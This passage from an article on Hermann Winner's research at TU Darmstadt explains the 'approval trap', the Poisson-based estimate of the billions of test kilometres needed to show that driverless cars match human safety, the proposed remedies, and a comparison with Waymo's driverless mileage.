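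In the preface, Winner wrote that he had long had such a book in mind and that Gabriele Wolf, a research assistant at FZD, prompted him to start it. Wolf and Stephan Hakuli supported the authors, dealt with the publisher and compiled the manuscript alongside their research. Winner supplied the idea, the lectures behind it and no doubt his contacts in industry, but he credited his co-editors with running the project.

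The first four chapters of the 2009 edition covered what people can and cannot do at the wheel, models of driver behaviour, the effect of assistance on road safety, and the design of systems that drivers can understand. All four assume a human driver. The third German edition followed in 2015 and the English one in 2016, with Felix Lotz and Christina Singer in Wolf's place. The book had grown considerably by then, and Conduct-by-Wire was chapter 60 of the English edition. Lotz was working on how automated vehicles plan their behaviour, which shows where FZD's research was heading. But the publisher's description of Winner, Hakuli and colleagues, *Handbook of Driver Assistance Systems*, still starts with sensors and actuators, moves on to the driver interface, and ends with systems for commercial vehicles and motorcycles.

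The latest edition, from 2024, has a new title, *Handbuch Assistiertes und Automatisiertes Fahren* ("Handbook of Assisted and Automated Driving"). Five established researchers from other institutions replaced Winner's own assistants as his co-editors: Klaus Dietmayer, Lutz Eckstein, Meike Jipp, Markus Maurer and Christoph Stiller.

Winner had already edited *Autonomous Driving* with Maurer, Christian Gerdes and Barbara Lenz. The book appeared in German in 2015 and in English in 2016. It resulted from the Daimler and Benz Foundation's Villa Ladenburg project, where Winner had served on the core team. It covers legal and social questions as well as technology, and Winner co-wrote its chapter on the release of autonomous vehicles.

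*Three Decades of Driver Assistance Systems* (Bengler, Dietmayer and colleagues, 2014), a survey by six German professors including Winner, Maurer and Stiller, explains the reasoning behind this change of subject. It describes a gradual path to automation. Early systems such as anti-lock brakes, in series production from 1978, used sensors that measure only the car's own motion. ACC and parking aids added sensors that detect the car's surroundings. Later systems combined several such sensors and took over both steering and speed in limited situations, such as traffic jams. The professors expected this path to lead eventually to cars that drive themselves everywhere and coordinate with one another. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show who wrote what.

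Bengler and colleagues thought better sensors and software would not be enough. They argued that before a car may take over decisions from its driver, its maker has to show that the risk is no greater than with a human at the wheel. In 2014 there was no valid way to measure how well a human or a car drives, and they warned that this gap could delay the development of assistance systems for decades.

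## The calculation behind the "approval trap" for self-driving cars

Winner and Walther Wachenfeld, a doctoral candidate at FZD, estimated the size of this gap in their chapter of the Villa Ladenburg book. They imagined that engineers had finished a self-driving car and had to show that it was at least as safe as a human driver before its production release. With the test methods of the time, this would have taken billions of kilometres of driving. Winner called this problem the approval trap (*Freigabefalle*) in his last lecture.

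### What the driver contributes to a test

Carmakers already drive long distances before a production release. Mercedes-Benz covered 36 million test kilometres with the E-Class it presented in 2009, and testing a single driver assistance system can take up to 2 million. The distances are long partly because the events of interest are rare. In one set of trials, an emergency braking assistant intervened only once every 50,000 to 100,000 km, and its more critical second stage never activated.

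Even 36 million km covers only a small sample of what can happen on the road, but it is enough because the car has a driver. Test drivers check controllability in a number of example situations. If they can correct the system there, engineers conclude that anyone with a driving licence can do so in other situations too. The proof therefore relies heavily on the licence. Licence holders have passed a test and have also spent years on the road in roles other than driver, learning how people behave there.

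This reasoning fails once nobody is driving. A car that handles a thousand example situations may still fail in the next one, and there is no licence to show that it can cope. Wachenfeld and Winner knew of no valid way to test a machine for the abilities that people are assumed to have under the licensing rules. Test driving also becomes less realistic, because other road users may react differently to a car with someone at the wheel than to an empty one.

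Experience with aircraft and trains offers little help, because airline pilots still supervise their automation and Nuremberg's driverless underground runs on closed tracks with external monitoring. A self-driving car has to share ordinary roads with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers.

### Counting fatal accidents instead

The only other measure Wachenfeld and Winner knew was the accident record. In 2012, German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion km of driving, or one every 210 million km. Drivers make many mistakes, but very few of those mistakes kill anyone. According to *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk at Dagstuhl by Winner, Graupner and Wachenfeld (2015), an average driver covers about 770,000 km in a lifetime and causes 1.4 reported accidents, and about one driver in 450 causes a fatal one.

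A test therefore has to deal with very small numbers of events, for which Wachenfeld and Winner used the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of seeing exactly k events when they happen independently and at a constant average rate:

P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the number of fatal accidents one would expect during the test. It depends on two ratios. The distance factor a_s is the test distance divided by 210 million km. The performance factor a_p is how many times farther the tested car travels between fatal accidents than today's vehicles do. The expected number is then

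λ = a_s / a_p

Suppose an ordinary car and one that is twice as good each drive 420 million km, a distance factor of 2. The expected number of fatal accidents is two for the ordinary car and one for the better car. But there is a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that the better car has exactly one, and a 14% chance (e⁻²) that the ordinary car has none. Over all possible outcomes, the better car has more fatal accidents than the ordinary car in about 18% of such comparisons.

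Scientists commonly accept a 5% risk of this kind of error. A car as safe as today's average has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, of driving three times the reference distance, 630 million km, without a fatal accident. For a worse car, the probability is lower. If their car drove that far without a fatal accident, developers could say with reasonable confidence that it was not worse than average.

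A good car would usually fail this test too. One that exactly matches the average has only a 5% chance of passing. For a 50% chance, e^(−3/a_p) must equal 0.5, so a_p must be 3 / ln 2, or about 4.3. The car would therefore have to be more than four times as safe as today's traffic.

A longer test can allow for a few accidents and so give a less outstanding car a fair chance. The same formula yields these values:

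| Fatal accidents allowed | Test distance needed | Performance factor for a 50% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 billion km | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 billion km | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.32 billion km | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.63 billion km | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.92 billion km | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.21 billion km | 1.9 |

For a car about twice as good as today's, Wachenfeld and Winner rounded the distance factor to 10, which gives 2.1 billion km. A thousand cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need almost five years to cover that distance, with about five fatal accidents expected along the way.

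On motorways, where there is one fatal accident per 662 million km driven, the same test takes 6.62 billion km. In the survey *Automatisiertes Fahren*, Steininger (2021), a vehicle safety expert at the testing company TÜV SÜD, compares this distance to 17,000 trips to the moon. Motorways are among the easiest roads to automate, but proving that a car is as safe as human drivers takes longest there because people have so few fatal accidents on them. Developers might also have to restart the test whenever they changed the system.

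Less severe accidents happen more often, so measuring their rate takes less test driving. The Dagstuhl talk gives 2.5 million km between accidents with injuries, so a distance factor of 10 would mean 25 million km, less than Mercedes-Benz drove with the E-Class. But a low injury rate doesn't establish a low death rate. A car might avoid most collisions in slow traffic but very occasionally fail to brake at high speed.

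### How much depends on the assumptions

Wachenfeld and Winner described their assumptions as freely chosen. The most important is that self-driving cars must be no worse than human drivers, and they did not claim that society would insist on this. Motorcyclists accept a much higher risk because they enjoy riding, and attitudes to nuclear power differ between countries and change over time. If people valued self-driving cars enough to accept more risk, the test could be shorter.

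According to Steininger, the German transport minister's ethics commission later considered approval justifiable only if automated driving could be expected to cause less harm than human driving. If it met this condition, the commission held, unavoidable remaining risks need not prevent approval. Steininger concluded, however, that nobody could prove the reduction in harm statistically before the cars were on the market.

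The Poisson distribution is a reasonable model for accidents among millions of different drivers, but it fits a self-driving fleet less well because cars with the same software share its faults. If the software misreads a certain kind of roadworks, for example, many cars may fail there in the same week, so their accidents are not independent. A test that happened to miss such roadworks would make the fleet look safer than it is.

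The reference distance is also less precise than it looks, because dividing all the kilometres driven by the number of accidents counts each accident once, even if two vehicles were involved. A single car is therefore involved in a fatal accident more often than once every 210 million km, though its driver is not always at fault. Depending on how one assigns blame, the required distance could shrink considerably, but it would still be hundreds of millions of kilometres.

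### Ways out of the trap

Wachenfeld and Winner proposed introducing automation in small steps, with each release extending the speed, area or degree of automation slightly beyond what was already approved. Developers would like to start in motorway traffic jams, where speeds are low and few things can happen, but starting where people drive badly would be better statistically. Accidents are more frequent there, so it would take less driving to show that a machine is better.

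They also wanted to replace most random driving with selected tests. If a car handles the critical situations, it can presumably handle the harmless ones, so developers could collect critical situations on the road and test only those. This requires a reliable measure of how critical a situation is, and none existed.

Simulation could run such tests quickly and in parallel, but its results are only as accurate as its models of sensors and other road users. Mathematical proofs that a car will never collide likewise hold only as long as the real car behaves like the model. Wachenfeld and Winner therefore expected some real driving to remain necessary, at least to check the simulations.

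Another proposal was to run the automation in the background while a human drives. The software receives the sensor data and decides what it would do, but does not control the car. Engineers compare its decisions with the driver's. At Dagstuhl, Winner and colleagues presented this as a way to evaluate the automation without danger and to collect data for better simulations. Its weakness is that the software's decisions would soon have put the car in a different situation from the one the driver is in. If the software would have changed lanes and the driver did not, the sensors keep recording from the driver's lane, and only a simulation can show how the lane change would have ended.

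Cheng Wang took up this approach at FZD under the name "silent testing". TU Darmstadt announced his doctoral exam on the subject for 26 October 2021, a month after Winner's last lecture. Silent testing produces far more data than anyone can look through, so engineers need a way to find the dangerous moments. Wang's 2022 paper with Winner and Christoph Popp on measuring how close a car is to a collision is relevant to this problem.

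Tesla does something similar with its customers' cars. In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) describe how the company runs new software in "shadow mode" and uses more than 200 triggers to pick out cases where the software may have made a mistake. This helps to improve the software, but Ullrich and colleagues note that Tesla does not explain how it uses the results to argue that the software is safe enough to drive.

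*How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (Wachenfeld, 2017), a dissertation with Winner as first examiner, responds to the trap by changing the requirement. Wachenfeld found that there was no economical way to prove, before mass use, that a self-driving car was safer than today's traffic. But it was also impossible to prove that traffic would become less safe, even if the car drove only about as safely as a novice. He therefore proposed two separate limits. Users would get an objective estimate of the lowest level of safety they might be exposed to, and society would set a maximum number of accidents. Companies would begin with few cars and add more as the data allowed.

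This plan is workable because it no longer requires certainty in advance. However, some of the evidence comes from accidents on public roads, and Wachenfeld left it to society to decide how much harm would be acceptable.

FZD is still looking for a shorter test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by the supplier Continental, reviewed the known ways to reduce test driving. The study used automatic emergency braking as its example and required that the system not brake without cause more often than people cause rear-end collisions. Every approach had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

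Betschinske and colleagues also quote a draft international standard for "level 3" systems, which let drivers look away from the road but require them to take over on request. According to the draft, it seems appropriate to test these systems over about the same distance as today's systems, which drivers must watch constantly. If carmakers follow this advice, they will avoid the enormous distances of the approval trap but lack the proof that those distances would provide.

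### Who found the trap

One author biography says that Winner "discovered" the approval trap. The earliest known use of the term is in the title of a paper by Winner, Wolf and Weitzel for a congress in Baden-Baden in November 2010, which Steininger cites. In April 2011 Winner and Alexander Weitzel presented the problem again at a Darmstadt colloquium on whether future cars should cooperate with a driver or do without one. The proceedings were published as *Zukunft der Fahrzeugführung kooperativ oder autonom?* (Bruder and Winner, 2011). Cooperative concepts such as Conduct-by-Wire keep the driver as a fallback, so the trap was also an argument for research that FZD was itself pursuing.

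The best-known American estimate came in 2016 from Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They calculated that clear statistical evidence of safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Winner and his colleagues had identified and named the problem about six years earlier. *Introducing autonomous driving* (Winner, 2018) lists the RAND study alongside Winner's own papers.

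The mathematics is elementary, and engineers in other fields had long used it to work out how many hours a component must run without failing, so "discovered" is too strong. Winner's group recognised what it meant for cars without drivers, gave the problem a memorable name and kept returning to it. Winner also shares the credit with others in the group. Weitzel and Wolf were co-authors from the start, and Wachenfeld's name comes first on the chapter with the full derivation, although Steininger cites it with Winner's name first.

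The term has caught on in Germany. Steininger devotes a section to it and describes how PEGASUS, a federally funded project that ran from 2016 to 2019, replaced test distance with a catalogue of traffic scenarios, most of them for simulation. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, took up another point from the chapter, that the first accident will call any release into question, so the basis for the release should be transparent. They developed a five-stage release process for four research vehicles, three of which carried passengers at a public demonstration on a test track in 2023. Steininger's use of the term is better evidence of wider influence, because Maurer had edited the book with Winner.

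Winner still considered the problem unsolved after he retired. *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving* (Lippert, Glatzki and Winner, October 2022) described the safety approval of highly automated vehicles as "economically infeasible with current approaches".

### The test of deployment

By then, driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in American cities. When Winner spoke at Dagstuhl in 2015, Google's cars had covered less than 1% of the distance he thought necessary. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 270 million miles (about 435 million km) without a driver, about a fifth of the 2.1 billion km in Wachenfeld and Winner's main example.

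In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) applied the same kind of statistics to Waymo's early operation in San Francisco. They compared 1.24 million driverless miles up to February 2024 with the record of human ride-hailing drivers in the city. The human drivers had one crash with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,000 miles. Jäger and colleagues assumed that these drivers were mainly to blame for half of those crashes, or one every 170,000 miles.

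At that rate, one would expect about seven crashes in 1.24 million miles. Waymo's cars had two at most, so Jäger and colleagues were 97.6% confident that they were at least as safe as the human drivers. The result depends on judgement, because the researchers read 21 often incomplete crash reports and decided for themselves that Waymo was at fault in five. They could not compare fatal crashes because they had no figures on these for the human drivers.

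Waymo has since published a much larger comparison. Its own analysis of the 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, a performance factor of about 5.6. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but chance can hardly explain a difference of this size. At the German average of one injury accident every 2.5 million km, one would expect about 170 over the same distance.

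At the German average of one fatal accident every 210 million km, a fleet would be expected to have only two over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Even if Waymo's cars had had none, an average fleet would have about a 13% chance of doing equally well, which is too high for the 5% standard. To meet it, Waymo would need at least another 200 million km.

German averages are only a rough guide for judging Waymo, which drives mostly in cities, in a country with more road deaths per kilometre than Germany. The San Francisco drivers had a crash with a risk of injury about every 137,000 km, 18 times as often as German drivers have an accident with injuries. The rates differ partly because the definitions differ and partly because city traffic is denser.

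Winner's problem was how to prove safety before release. Nearly all of Waymo's record dates from after the company had started carrying passengers, so it doesn't refute the approval trap. Waymo released its cars on other grounds and then expanded area by area, much as Wachenfeld and Winner had recommended. They had also thought it unlikely that anyone would build a driverless car without first going through lower degrees of automation, but Waymo never sold a driver assistance system.

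Another of Winner's predictions has held up better so far. In *Scientists discuss opportunities of autonomous driving* (2015), an interview with him and Wachenfeld, he said that no car would drive itself everywhere and at all times within thirty years. Waymo's cars still drive only in selected areas. The company has also changed its cars' software many times, so its 270 million miles were driven by many different versions. By Wachenfeld and Winner's strict standard, each version would have needed its own test.
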